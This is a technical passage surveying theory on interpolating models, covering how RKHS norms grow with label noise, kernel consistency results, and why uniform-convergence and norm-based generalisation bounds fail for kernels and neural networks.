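In the second dataset the class means are only two standard deviations apart, so even the best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, misclassifies 15.9% of examples. Adding label noise hardly changed the norm here, because the model already had to fit many points on the wrong side of the boundary. The interpolating model's error stayed within 5% of the Bayes error. The norm behaved similarly on real data, rising sharply with 1% noise on MNIST but changing little even with 10% noise on the much more ambiguous TIMIT speech data.

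We can measure the harm from label noise with the MNIST results for 15,000 training images. Replacing 10% of the labels with a random digit changes 9% of them, since one replacement in ten happens to be correct. If a model has error $e$ on clean data and the noise in its training labels does no harm, its error on equally noisy test labels is $0.09+0.9e$. The table shows test errors in percent.

| Method | Clean labels | 10% random labels | If training noise did no harm |
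|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel | 2.39 | 11.41 | 11.15 |
| Gaussian kernel | 2.07 | 12.16 | 10.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.60 | 21.21 | 13.14 |

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image, also fits the training data perfectly, but it spreads every wrong label to nearby images, while the Laplacian kernel spreads almost none. Both kernels' accuracy stayed well above chance even when Belkin and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels.

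The two kernels differ much more in how quickly they fit noise. The next table gives the number of passes through the data that gradient descent needed to get every training label right.

| Kernel | Labels | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | true | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplacian | random | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian | true | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian | random | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

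Like the ReLU networks of Zhang and colleagues, the Laplacian kernel fitted random labels after only a little extra training. The Gaussian kernel fits them less easily but generalises about as well, so the ease of fitting random labels can't determine generalisation.

### Why the norm has to be large

Belkin and colleagues proved that for the Gaussian kernel the norm must grow quickly. If the labels are noisy and the inputs lie in a bounded region of $\mathbb R^d$, then with high probability any function $h$ in the RKHS that fits the $n$ training labels with a margin has

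$$\|h\| > A\,e^{B\,n^{1/d}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive constants that depend on the margin. The result doesn't depend on how one finds $h$.

The proof runs uniform convergence backwards. Let the labels be $\pm1$, let $t$ be the margin and use the hinge loss $\max(0,\,t-y\,h(x))$. If the less likely label at some input has probability $p$, no prediction there has an expected loss below $2tp$. Every function therefore has an expected loss of at least $2t$ times the Bayes error. A function that fits every label with margin $t$ has zero training loss, so its generalisation gap is at least that constant. (Belkin and colleagues state the theorem for a margin on a fixed share of the examples, but their proof uses it on all of them.)

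For functions in a ball of radius $R$, a classical theorem limits the gap to $C_1\gamma+C_2\sqrt{V_\gamma/n}$. The fat-shattering dimension $V_\gamma$ is the largest number of points at which functions in the ball can lie at least $\gamma$ above or below chosen thresholds in every combination. For small enough $\gamma$, $V_\gamma$ must be at least a constant times $n$ for the gap to be as large as the noise requires. But functions in a Gaussian RKHS are so smooth that $V_\gamma$ is at most of order $\log^d(R/\gamma)$. Together these bounds give $\log^d(R/\gamma)\ge cn$ for some constant $c>0$, and solving for $R$ gives the theorem.

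Most bounds for kernel methods have the form $C_1+C_2\|f\|^a/n^b$, and the norm-ball bound is the case $a=1$, $b=\tfrac12$. With noisy labels, the norm grows at least exponentially in a power of $n$, which is faster than any fixed power of $n$, so all these bounds go to infinity as $n$ grows. In two dimensions with $A=B=1$ and 10,000 examples, the norm is at least $e^{100}\approx10^{43}$.

The lower limit on the norm grows much more slowly in high dimensions, however. At $d=50$, $n^{1/d}$ grows from 1.15 at 1,000 examples to 1.32 at a million. If $B=1$, the limit rises by 19% over that range, while $\sqrt n$ rises 32-fold. If $A=1$ as well, the limit stays below $\sqrt n$ from about ten examples to about $10^{104}$. In 50 dimensions the size of the limit therefore depends mainly on the theorem's unspecified constants, and the norms that Belkin and colleagues measured in $\mathbb R^{50}$ do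 not test its exponential rate.

A weaker limit holds in every dimension and for every bounded kernel. Suppose the Bayes error is 0.1 and $f$ fits every label exactly. Under the loss $\min(1,\max(0,1-yf(x)))$, its training loss is 0 and its expected loss is at least 0.1. The norm-ball bound is then $2RB/\sqrt n$ plus the confidence term, where $B^2$ is again the largest value of $k(x,x)$. It can only hold if this sum is at least 0.1, however large $n$ is, so the norm has to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* makes the same point about any bound that adds a complexity term to the training error. Once a model fits noisy data perfectly, the complexity term has to account for all of the error due to noise.

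A useful bound must therefore lie between the Bayes error and the error of random guessing. When 80% of the labels are replaced at random, the Bayes error for the overlapping classes is about 43%, and guessing gives 50%. A bound would need almost exact constants to fall between these values, and Belkin and colleagues knew of no bound that did.

### Interpolation with Sobolev kernels in fixed dimension

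Theorems show that fitting noise can do substantial harm, although it appeared to do little in the experiments. Suppose $y=f^*(x)+\xi$, where $\xi$ is independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The excess error of a model $f$ is the average of $(f(x)-f^*(x))^2$ over new inputs. A method is consistent if its excess error goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that minimum-norm interpolation with the Laplacian kernel $e^{-c\|x-y\|}$ is not consistent in any fixed odd dimension, even if one chooses the width $1/c$ after seeing the data. With $n$ points in a bounded region, the typical distance between neighbours is about $n^{-1/d}$. There are two cases:

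- If the kernel is at least about as wide as this distance, the RKHS norm is a Sobolev norm that limits how sharply the function can change. Having fitted a wrong label at $x_i$, the function stays wrong over a ball of radius about $n^{-1/d}$. Each ball has a volume of about $1/n$, and there are about $n$ of them, so the total error does not shrink.
- If the kernel is much narrower, the function falls back towards zero between the training points. It then misses most of $f^*$.

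The constants in the two cases can be chosen so that the cases overlap and together cover every bandwidth. Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, extended the result to every fixed dimension and every kernel whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of order between $d/2$ and $3d/4$. This range includes the order of the ReLU tangent kernel, $(d+1)/2$, when $d$ is at least 3. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proves inconsistency for a class of kernels that depend only on $x-y$, again for any bandwidth.

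Fitting only part of the noise can also cause inconsistency. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mind the spikes* that, for the same range of orders, a function is inconsistent if its training error is below the noise level by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant times the minimum needed to interpolate. Gradient descent meets both conditions if it runs long enough to fit part of the noise. They also proved inconsistency for ReLU tangent kernels of any fixed depth.

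In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) go beyond Hilbert spaces, using norms that integrate the $p$-th power of the derivatives for any $p\ge1$. They consider every interpolating function whose norm is within a factor $c$ of the minimum. In the usual case $p=2$, their lower bound on the excess error is proportional to $c^{-d/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the excess smoothness. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, allowing twice the minimum norm divides the bound by 64 in three dimensions and by about $10^{29}$ in 49. The bound therefore guarantees very little excess error in high dimensions.

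Their proof builds an interpolating function by placing a bump of width about $n^{-1/d}$ on each training point. By the scaling rule for narrow bumps, each has a squared norm of about $n^{2\alpha/d}$, so the whole function has a norm of about $n^{1/2+\alpha/d}$. The minimum-norm interpolating function has a norm no larger than this, so its norm-ball bound grows at most as $n^{\alpha/d}$. For $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and a million examples, that is a factor of 10 in three dimensions and 1.009 in 784. This growth is much milder than with the Gaussian kernel, but the bound still does not fall with more data.

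Yang (2025) showed in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* that interpolation with bounded kernels is always inconsistent when the error is measured in certain norms slightly stronger than the $L^2$ norm.

### How a model can fit noise without harm

Haas and colleagues also found a way around these theorems. Take an ordinary kernel $k$ and add a small multiple $\rho$ of a very narrow kernel, such as a Laplacian whose width is far below the distance between training points. On the training points the narrow kernel is almost the identity matrix, because it is 1 when the two inputs coincide and nearly 0 otherwise. The coefficients of the interpolating function are therefore

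$$c=(K+\rho I)^{-1}y.$$

At the training points the smooth part and the spikes add up to $Kc+\rho c=y$, so the function fits every label. Almost everywhere else the spikes vanish, leaving $\sum_i c_ik(x,x_i)$, which is the solution of kernel ridge regression. This standard, consistent method minimises the training error plus a penalty on the squared norm. If $\rho$ goes to zero slowly enough as $n$ grows, the interpolating function is also consistent in any fixed dimension. With a suitable $\rho$ it converges at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

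As $\rho$ goes to zero, the norm-ball bound goes to infinity while the excess error goes to zero. Averaged over the noise, the squared norm $y^\top(K+\rho I)^{-1}y$ is at least $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $(K+\rho I)^{-1}$. When ridge regression works well, it fits only a small share of the $n$ directions, so most eigenvalues of $K$ are far below $\rho$ and the trace is close to $n/\rho$. If $k(x,x)=1$, the bound $RB/\sqrt n$ is then at least about $\sigma/\sqrt\rho$.

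The same construction works for networks. Haas and colleagues showed that adding a small, fast sine wave to the ReLU has nearly the same effect as adding a spike to the tangent kernel. They trained a network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle, using a wave with amplitude about 0.014 and frequency 100. The network fitted every point and came close to the best possible test error, while an ordinary ReLU network overfitted. Haas and colleagues also point out that two kernels with the same RKHS can differ arbitrarily in how well they generalise.

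In high dimensions, an ordinary kernel can act like one with spikes. Consider linear regression with a few informative coordinates and $N$ others, each with a small variance $s^2$. Over the $N$ coordinates, the inner product of two different examples is near zero, while that of an example with itself is about $s^2N$. These coordinates therefore add roughly $s^2N\cdot I$ to the kernel matrix, which acts like the ridge penalty $\rho I$. Fitting the noise with them takes weights of squared length about $n\sigma^2/(s^2N)$, which adds about $n\sigma^2/N$ to the test error. This is small if $N$ is much larger than $n$, and the penalty barely shrinks the weights on the informative coordinates if $s^2N$ is much smaller than $n$. With 1,000 examples, 100,000 extra coordinates and $s^2=0.001$, the penalty is 100 and the noise adds 1% of $\sigma^2$. Bartlett and colleagues call this self-induced regularisation.

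Nonlinear kernels on a high-dimensional sphere behave similarly. Two random unit vectors have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt d$, so a term $(x\cdot y)^k$ in the kernel's power series is 1 on the diagonal of $K$ and about $d^{-k/2}$ elsewhere. When $n$ is much smaller than $d^k$, this term acts like a multiple of the identity. If $n=d^\gamma$, terms of degree below $\gamma$ fit the signal and those above it fit the noise. When $\gamma$ is a whole number, the terms of that degree fit some of each. Consistent with this, *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) finds that interpolation is inconsistent at whole-number values of $\gamma$. At other values it can be optimal or suboptimal, depending on the smoothness of $f^*$.

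However, such a kernel learns very little. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, proved that the common kernels, including fully connected tangent kernels of any depth, are consistent in this high-dimensional setting only if $f^*$ is a low-degree polynomial. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels, so $\gamma\approx1.65$, and under this theory a kernel could learn only a linear rule. Yet the test error of 1.24% is far lower than any linear classifier achieves on these images. Real digits evidently do not fill their 784 dimensions, and neither the fixed-dimension theorems nor the high-dimensional ones describe them exactly.

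Whether fitting noise is harmless also depends on which norm is minimised. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that it can be harmless in linear regression that minimises the $\ell_p$ norm $(\sum_j|w_j|^p)^{1/p}$ of the weights, for every $p>1$ and without assuming Gaussian inputs. For $p=1$ there is a counterexample in which the inputs are random signs times a scale, and the excess error grows at least as fast as $\sigma^2\log n$ with constant probability. Earlier proofs that $\ell_1$ interpolation is harmless depended on Gaussian inputs.

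### Predicting the error from eigenvalues

Since the norm does not track the error, theorists have looked for quantities that do. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) first sorted methods that learn from noisy data into three groups. Overfitting is benign if the excess error goes to zero as $n$ grows, catastrophic if the error goes to infinity (or to the level of guessing, for a classifier), and tempered if it settles in between.

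They then used a formula that several groups had derived with methods from statistical physics. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the kernel over the input distribution, and let $v_i$ be the coefficients of $f^*$ in the matching eigenfunctions. For interpolation, the expected squared error on new noisy data is approximately

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\Big(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\Big),\qquad L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},$$

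where $\kappa$ is the number for which $\sum_iL_i=n$. Each $L_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the $i$-th component the model learns. The $n$ examples amount to a budget of $n$ units of learning, which goes first to the components with large eigenvalues. As $n$ grows, $\kappa$ shrinks and the model learns every component of $f^*$, so only the noise remains, multiplied by the fraction in front.

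If $\lambda_i=i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$, replacing the sums by integrals gives $\sum L_i^2=(1-1/\beta)\,n$. The fraction $n/(n-\sum L_i^2)$ is then $\beta$, and the excess error tends to $(\beta-1)\sigma^2$, which is tempered overfitting. For a Sobolev kernel of order $s$ on a $d$-dimensional set, $\beta=2s/d$, so the excess error is $2\alpha\sigma^2/d$, where $\alpha=s-d/2$. For the Laplacian and ReLU tangent kernels it is $\sigma^2/d$, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power, so the fraction goes to infinity and the overfitting is catastrophic. Adding a fixed ridge penalty makes the overfitting benign for all of these kernels.

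Experiments on random inputs from a sphere confirmed all three patterns. Mallinar and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with flipped labels. When the networks fitted every label, their test error levelled off above the optimum, at a value that rose with the noise. On two-class house-number images, the error of networks whose training was stopped early came close to the optimum as $n$ grew.

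The formula assumes that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables, which can make it inaccurate in low dimensions. In one dimension the Laplacian interpolant approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports approximately the same for the two-layer ReLU tangent kernel. At a fraction $u$ of the way between two points, the noise in the prediction has variance $((1-u)^2+u^2)\sigma^2$, which averages to $\tfrac23\sigma^2$. The formula correctly predicts tempered overfitting, but it gives a variance of $\sigma^2$, which is 50% too high.

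*Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) has since proved that tempered and catastrophic overfitting occur under the weaker assumption of sub-Gaussian features (variables whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's). *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* (Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro, 2024) uses the formula to study whether tuning the bandwidth can make the Gaussian kernel consistent on a sphere of fixed dimension. The formula predicts that it cannot. If the bandwidth shrinks more slowly than the distance between neighbouring points, the error goes to infinity, and if it shrinks faster, the model does no better in the limit than always predicting zero. If the two shrink at the same rate, the error stays finite, but with enough noise it is still worse than predicting zero. The paper also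 finds a case of benign overfitting in which the dimension grows more slowly than any power of $n$.

The formula is much more accurate than the norm-ball bound, but it is not a guarantee. It requires the input distribution and the coefficients of $f^*$, which can be only partly estimated from the training data, and it gives the average error of one method on one problem. It also describes a fixed kernel, whose eigenvalues do not change during training.

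## Norms that grow with the training set

When a kernel machine fits noisy labels exactly, its norm has to grow with the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter found similar growth in the norms of ordinary networks trained on clean labels. They also proved that for some learning problems no bound based on uniform convergence can be useful, even if it covers only the functions that training returns.

Their networks were fully connected, with ReLU activations, five layers and 1,024 neurons per layer. They trained them on MNIST subsets of different sizes $n$, one image at a time, and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. A common stopping rule is important here because the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, pushes the weights up for as long as training continues. They measured the following:

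- The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$.
- The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$.
- The product of the layers' spectral norms grew about as fast as $n$.
- The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and a similar one by Neyshabur and coauthors, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$.

With 16 times as many images, the test error is therefore 3.3 times smaller and the bounds are 6.6 times larger. The last exponent follows roughly from the others. The bounds divide each layer's distance from the starting point by its spectral norm, multiply the total distance by the product of spectral norms, and divide by $\sqrt n$. If the spectral norms grow evenly across the five layers, each grows as $n^{0.2}$, and the total exponent is $1+0.4-0.2-0.5=0.7$.

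The growth depends on how one trains. The table gives the exponent of $n$ in each case.

| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one image per step | −0.43 | 0.68 |
| The same, with the median margin in the bounds | −0.43 | 0.48 |
| Five layers, 32 images per step | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 neurons | −0.35 | −0.066 |

With larger batches the bounds fall, but only about half as fast as the error. The second row is less favourable than it looks, because half of the training images count as mistakes in a bound that uses the median margin. The exponent was 0.94 for networks of width 128 and 0.79 for networks of width 2,000. At a fixed 16,384 images, reducing the batch size raised the bounds by a factor of about 100 and slightly lowered the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches add noise to the updates, which moves the weights further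 from their starting point without harming the predictions.

Centring the class somewhere better than the starting point does not stop it growing with $n$, because two networks that start from the same weights and train on separate samples also end up further apart as $n$ grows. The same is true of two networks that see the same images in a different order. Yet every network on the straight line between two such solutions has the same test error as they do, so most of the long distance the weights move is in directions that hardly matter for accuracy.

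The spikes described in the previous section are another possible cause. A network could raise its scores sharply at the training points without moving its decision boundary, which would make its training margins much larger than its test margins. On MNIST, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the difference between the average training and test margins fell as $n^{-0.33}$, so spikes of this kind explain only a small part of the problem.

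### The mirrored training set

The smallest class to which one could apply uniform convergence contains only the functions that the algorithm returns on all but an atypical fraction $\delta$ of training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter used a linear classifier to show that even this class can give a vacuous bound.

Each input has a signal part $x_1$ with a few coordinates and a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $x_1=2yu$ for a fixed vector $u$ of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with variance $32/D$, so $x_2$ has a squared length of about 32 and no connection to the label. The weights start at zero. One gradient step of size 1 per example adds $yx$ to them, which gives

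$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The classifier is right when $y\,f(x)$ is positive. The signal always contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$. A training example also overlaps with its own noise, which is part of $w_2$, and this adds about 32. The overlap with the noise of the other examples is random, with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D=1000n$, that is about 1, and $y\,f(x)$ is then

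- about $4+32=36$ on a training example;
- about 4 on a new example, so the error is roughly 4 in 100,000;
- about $4-32=-28$ on a training example whose noise part has its sign reversed.

Let $S$ be the training set and $S'$ the same set with only the sign of every noise vector flipped. The classifier trained on $S$ gets every example in $S'$ wrong. Yet $S'$ is exactly as likely a training set as $S$, because normal noise is symmetric.

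Let $\mathcal T$ be any collection of training sets with total probability at least $1-\delta$. Then $S$ and $S'$ each fall outside $\mathcal T$ with probability at most $\delta$. The classifier trained on $S$ is also unlikely to have an expected loss above some small $\epsilon$, or to get any example in $S'$ right. If $\delta<\tfrac14$, these four probabilities add up to less than 1, so some training set $S$ avoids all four failures. For that $S$, the set $S'$ is also in $\mathcal T$, and the class contains a function with an expected loss of at most $\epsilon$ and a loss of 1 on $S'$. The largest difference between training and expected loss over the class is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$. To avoid this, $\mathcal T$ would have to leave out one member of almost every mirrored pair, or about half of all training sets.

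The norm-ball bound fails here, as expected. The weight vector has length about $6\sqrt n$ and the inputs have length about 5.7. With a loss that reaches zero at a margin of 36, twice the complexity is $2\cdot6\sqrt n\cdot5.7/(36\sqrt n)\approx1.9$ for every $n$. The mirrored set also rules out bounds based on any other description of the weights, because none can give a smaller class than the one in the proof.

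Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference in both directions. This is because the offending function does badly on the training set and well on new data, which is the harmless direction. In practice the theorem still covers most known methods. The argument with random signs, for example, bounds both directions by the same Rademacher complexity, so the complexity must be large if either difference is. Nagarajan and Kolter prove a similar result for standard PAC-Bayes bounds on a single network. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average loss of a random network drawn near the trained one, and proofs then transfer the guarantee to the trained network.

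They also say that uniform convergence may still work if gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. In the linear example, setting $w_2$ to zero leaves an accurate classifier with few weights and a good bound, but the bound does not apply to the classifier that gradient descent found.

The second example is a ReLU network trained in the ordinary way. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the network has one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons. The mirrored set is made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell as $n^{-0.5}$, but the network still misclassified every point in the mirrored set. The effect depends on the spheres being close together. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data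 and the mirrored set perfectly.

### A kernel machine with the same problem

The third example is an infinitely wide network with exponential activations. Its hidden weights stay at their random initial values, and only the output weights, which start at zero, change. One gradient step on the example $(x,y)$ adds $y\,k(x,z)$ to the output at every input $z$, where

$$k(x,z)=\exp\left(\Big\|\frac{x+z}2\Big\|^2\right).$$

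This follows from a Gaussian integral over the hidden weights, with a convenient choice of step size. The function $k$ is a kernel because it equals $e^{\|x\|^2/4}e^{\|z\|^2/4}e^{x\cdot z/2}$, so the trained network is a kernel machine, $f=\sum_iy_ik(x_i,\cdot)$.

Each input has $2D$ coordinates. The first half is $yu$, where $u$ now has squared length $D/4$, and the second half is standard normal noise. The mirrored set flips the signs of the first half and the label and keeps the noise. The next table gives the typical size of a single training example's contribution to the output.

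| Evaluated at | Same example or its original | Another example with the same label | An example with the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | $e^{5D/4}$ | $e^{3D/4}$ | $e^{D/2}$ |
| A new example | none | $e^{3D/4}$ | $e^{D/2}$ |
| A mirrored example | $e^{D}$, with the wrong sign | $e^{3D/4}$ | $e^{D/2}$ |

The largest term decides the sign unless enough smaller ones outweigh it. New examples are classified correctly and mirrored ones incorrectly, in both cases typically by a factor of $e^{D/4}$. So $D$ needs to grow only like $\log n$, and the failure does not require more input coordinates than examples.

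This is the most damaging of the three examples for RKHS bounds. The labels contain no noise, unlike in the theorem of Belkin and colleagues, and every trained function lies in one fixed RKHS. If every input had the typical length, the squared norm of $f$ would be about $ne^{5D/4}$, and the largest kernel value $B^2$ would be $e^{5D/4}$. The training margin would also be about $e^{5D/4}$. Twice the complexity of the ball, divided by the margin, is then 2 for every $n$. Replacing the ball with another subset of the RKHS does not fix the two-sided bound if the subset contains the functions that training typically returns.

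### Applying uniform convergence to a neighbour

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure and argue that the method is still useful if one applies it to a different function. Let $f$ be the trained function and $g$ a surrogate, a related function chosen for the proof. Then

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)=\big[L(f)-L(g)\big]+\big[L(g)-\hat L(g)\big]+\big[\hat L(g)-\hat L(f)\big].$$

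Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. In linear regression with noisy labels, Negrea and colleagues take $f$ to be the minimum-norm function that fits the data exactly, and $g$ to be the minimum-norm function that fits the same inputs with noiseless labels. The training loss of $g$ on the noisy labels is then the average squared noise, which approaches the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The middle term goes to zero under the conditions for benign overfitting. The first term measures the harm from fitting the noise, and Negrea and colleagues bound it with an earlier direct analysis rather than uniform convergence.

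The other example resembles the mirrored sets. The inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the label depends on whether at least half of the bits are 0. The classifier is right on every string except the complements of its training strings, which have every bit flipped. The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of each training string and averages over all their possible values. For 1,000 strings of 100 bits, discarding 20 bits is enough to bound the gap by about 0.014, while the class of original classifiers gives a bound of almost 1.

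Both surrogates require knowledge of the data distribution that nobody has for photographs, but they fit a widespread conjecture about deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that a trained network is the sum of a simple part, for which uniform convergence works, and a complicated part that fits the remaining training labels and does little harm to predictions on other inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture much the same, by analogy with $w_1$ and $w_2$ above.

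Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, use a different kind of bound instead. They study the regression problem from the previous section, in which many coordinates with small variances together act like a ridge penalty. If $\lambda$ is the sum of those variances, the minimum-norm interpolating function has a squared norm of about $\sigma^2n/\lambda$. Among functions with at most that norm, the largest gap between training and test error grows like the squared norm times the error in the estimated covariance of the inputs, which is about $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. With 1,000 examples and $\lambda=100$, as before, the product is $10\sigma^2\times0.32\approx3\sigma^2$, but fitting the noise adds only 1% of $\sigma^2$ to the error. As $n$ grows with $\lambda/n$ going to zero, the bound goes to infinity even though the harm from the noise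 goes to zero.

They also adapt the mirrored set. Reversing the uninformative coordinates makes the function predict roughly $-\xi$ where the label noise is $\xi$. Its squared error is then about $4\sigma^2$ on the mirrored data and $\sigma^2$ on new data, so no two-sided bound for this problem can be below $3\sigma^2$.

One solution is to bound the expected loss only for functions in the ball that fit the training data exactly. This excludes the function that causes the problem, since its training error is large. In the limit, the worst interpolating function with a norm up to $c$ times the minimum has an expected error of $c^2\sigma^2$. At $c=1$ this is $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible error, and a norm 10% above the minimum increases the error by at most 21%. The norm therefore explains generalisation here, but only together with the exact fit. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, but kernel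 features are usually not Gaussian.

### Bounds that use only the trained function

Practitioners would like to compute a bound from the trained network and the number of examples. Bartlett and Long (2020) show in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that such bounds must sometimes be very loose. Their result covers any valid bound for minimum-norm linear regression that depends only on the learned function, the number of examples and the confidence level, and that does not vary too erratically with the number of examples. For some natural distributions, the bound stays above a positive constant while the excess error goes to zero.

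Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove more broadly, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, that no bound depending only on the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight for an overparameterised class. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true loss for every algorithm and every distribution.

Suppose the class contains every way of labelling a very large set of inputs, and the true labelling is chosen at random. One algorithm happens to return the true labelling, so its expected loss is 0. Another returns a random labelling that agrees with the training set, and its expected loss is nearly one half. In both cases the learned function is a uniformly random labelling that agrees with the training examples, so we can't tell from the training set and the function which algorithm was used. A bound computed only from these two must therefore be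 about one half to be valid for the second algorithm, which is far too large for the first.

Gastpar and colleagues show that even a bound that depends on the algorithm cannot be uniformly tight across all distributions if the algorithm does well on certain ones. A bound can still be tight on the problems people care about, but only if its proof uses assumptions about those problems. An RKHS norm or determinant does not by itself provide such an assumption, but a proof could do so by showing that the labels of natural images can be fitted with a small norm.

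### Studies that rank generalisation measures

A bound that is too large may still rank networks correctly by generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this with more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They systematically varied common training choices and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the generalisation gap. Several norm-based measures did badly, and the product of spectral norms tended to be larger in networks that generalised better. The most successful measures were based on sharpness, which is how quickly the training loss rises under small changes to the weights.

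Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues built on this study in 2020. They argued that an average over many comparisons can hide consistent failures, so they judged each measure by its worst case over the different kinds of change. No measure was reliable for every kind of change.

Both studies looked mainly at the direction of change. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, plotted the measures against the size of the training set, which directly tests Nagarajan and Kolter's fifth criterion. One measure, the path norm, adds up the products of squared weights along every path from input to output, takes the square root and divides by $\sqrt n$. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily, faster than the test error. With Adam, an optimiser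 that adjusts the step size for each weight, it was around 0.1 and did not fall consistently. Cutting Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between $10^5$ and $10^6$, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the data grew. The test error was nearly the same in all three setups.

Whether this measure falls with more data therefore depends on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis point to a simpler case, linear regression, where theory predicts such a reversal. If training picks the interpolating solution with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, for $1<p\le2$, the solution's $\ell_r$ norm levels off as $n$ grows when $r>2(p-1)$ and does not when $r<2(p-1)$. Changing $p$ changes which solution training selects, and so can change whether a given $\ell_r$ norm levels off.

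The curves for Frobenius, spectral and PAC-Bayes measures also changed shape with the optimiser or learning rate. The parameter count did not depend on either, but it was of little use because it is the same for easy and hard datasets. One well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure gave almost identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed clearly.

The measure that did best in their tests depends on functions instead of weights. It uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, and the bound is smaller for datasets that random networks fit more often. The bound was below 1, ranked two-class versions of the three datasets correctly, and fell with the test error as the training set grew. To compute it, Zhang and Louis approximate the random network by a Gaussian process, a random function whose covariance is a fixed kernel.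 A kernel quantity can therefore pass the fifth test, which weight norms fail. However, the measure does not account for the optimiser or feature learning, so it describes the architecture and the data more than the trained network.

Other work brings the optimiser into the complexity measure itself. Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, apply Rademacher complexity to the set of updates that an optimiser could make from its next batch. Their measure is

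$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{u\in\mathcal U}\Big|\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\varepsilon_i\,\xi(Z_i)\cdot u\Big|,$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\mathcal U$ is the set of possible updates and $\xi(Z_i)$ is the error in the gradient from one example. Twice this quantity bounds the average size of the largest sampling error along any possible update, and this gives a guarantee on how much one step reduces the expected loss. It is not a bound on the gap of a finished network. Bounds on the gap can also use a class that depends on the algorithm, but the mirrored-set argument already applies to the smallest such class.

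Nagarajan later moved away from complexity measures. In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), he estimates the test error from unlabelled data by training two networks separately and counting how often they disagree. The estimate is very precise, but it requires fresh inputs and does not trace the error to a property of the weights.

### Determinants and the size of the training set

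The Koopman bounds are uniform over a class and are proved through Rademacher complexity, so no choice of determinant or Sobolev order can give a useful bound for a network that has mirrored training sets. The Koopman theorems do not cover any of Nagarajan and Kolter's three examples. The linear classifier has a null space, and the other two networks use ReLU and exponential activations, which the theorems do not permit. The ReLU network, which separates two spheres, comes close to meeting the conditions. Its first layer maps 1,000 inputs to 100,000 neurons, so the first weight matrix is almost certainly injective, and the mixed bound of Hashimoto and colleagues covers the narrow output layer. Repeating that experiment with a smoothed Leaky ReLU would test whether the problem extends to networks that the Koopman theorems cover.

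The published experiments don't settle how the determinant factors change with $n$. Neither Hashimoto and colleagues nor Mohammadigohari and colleagues varied the number of examples within a task. The measures that Zhang and Louis tested include spectral and Frobenius norms but no determinant.

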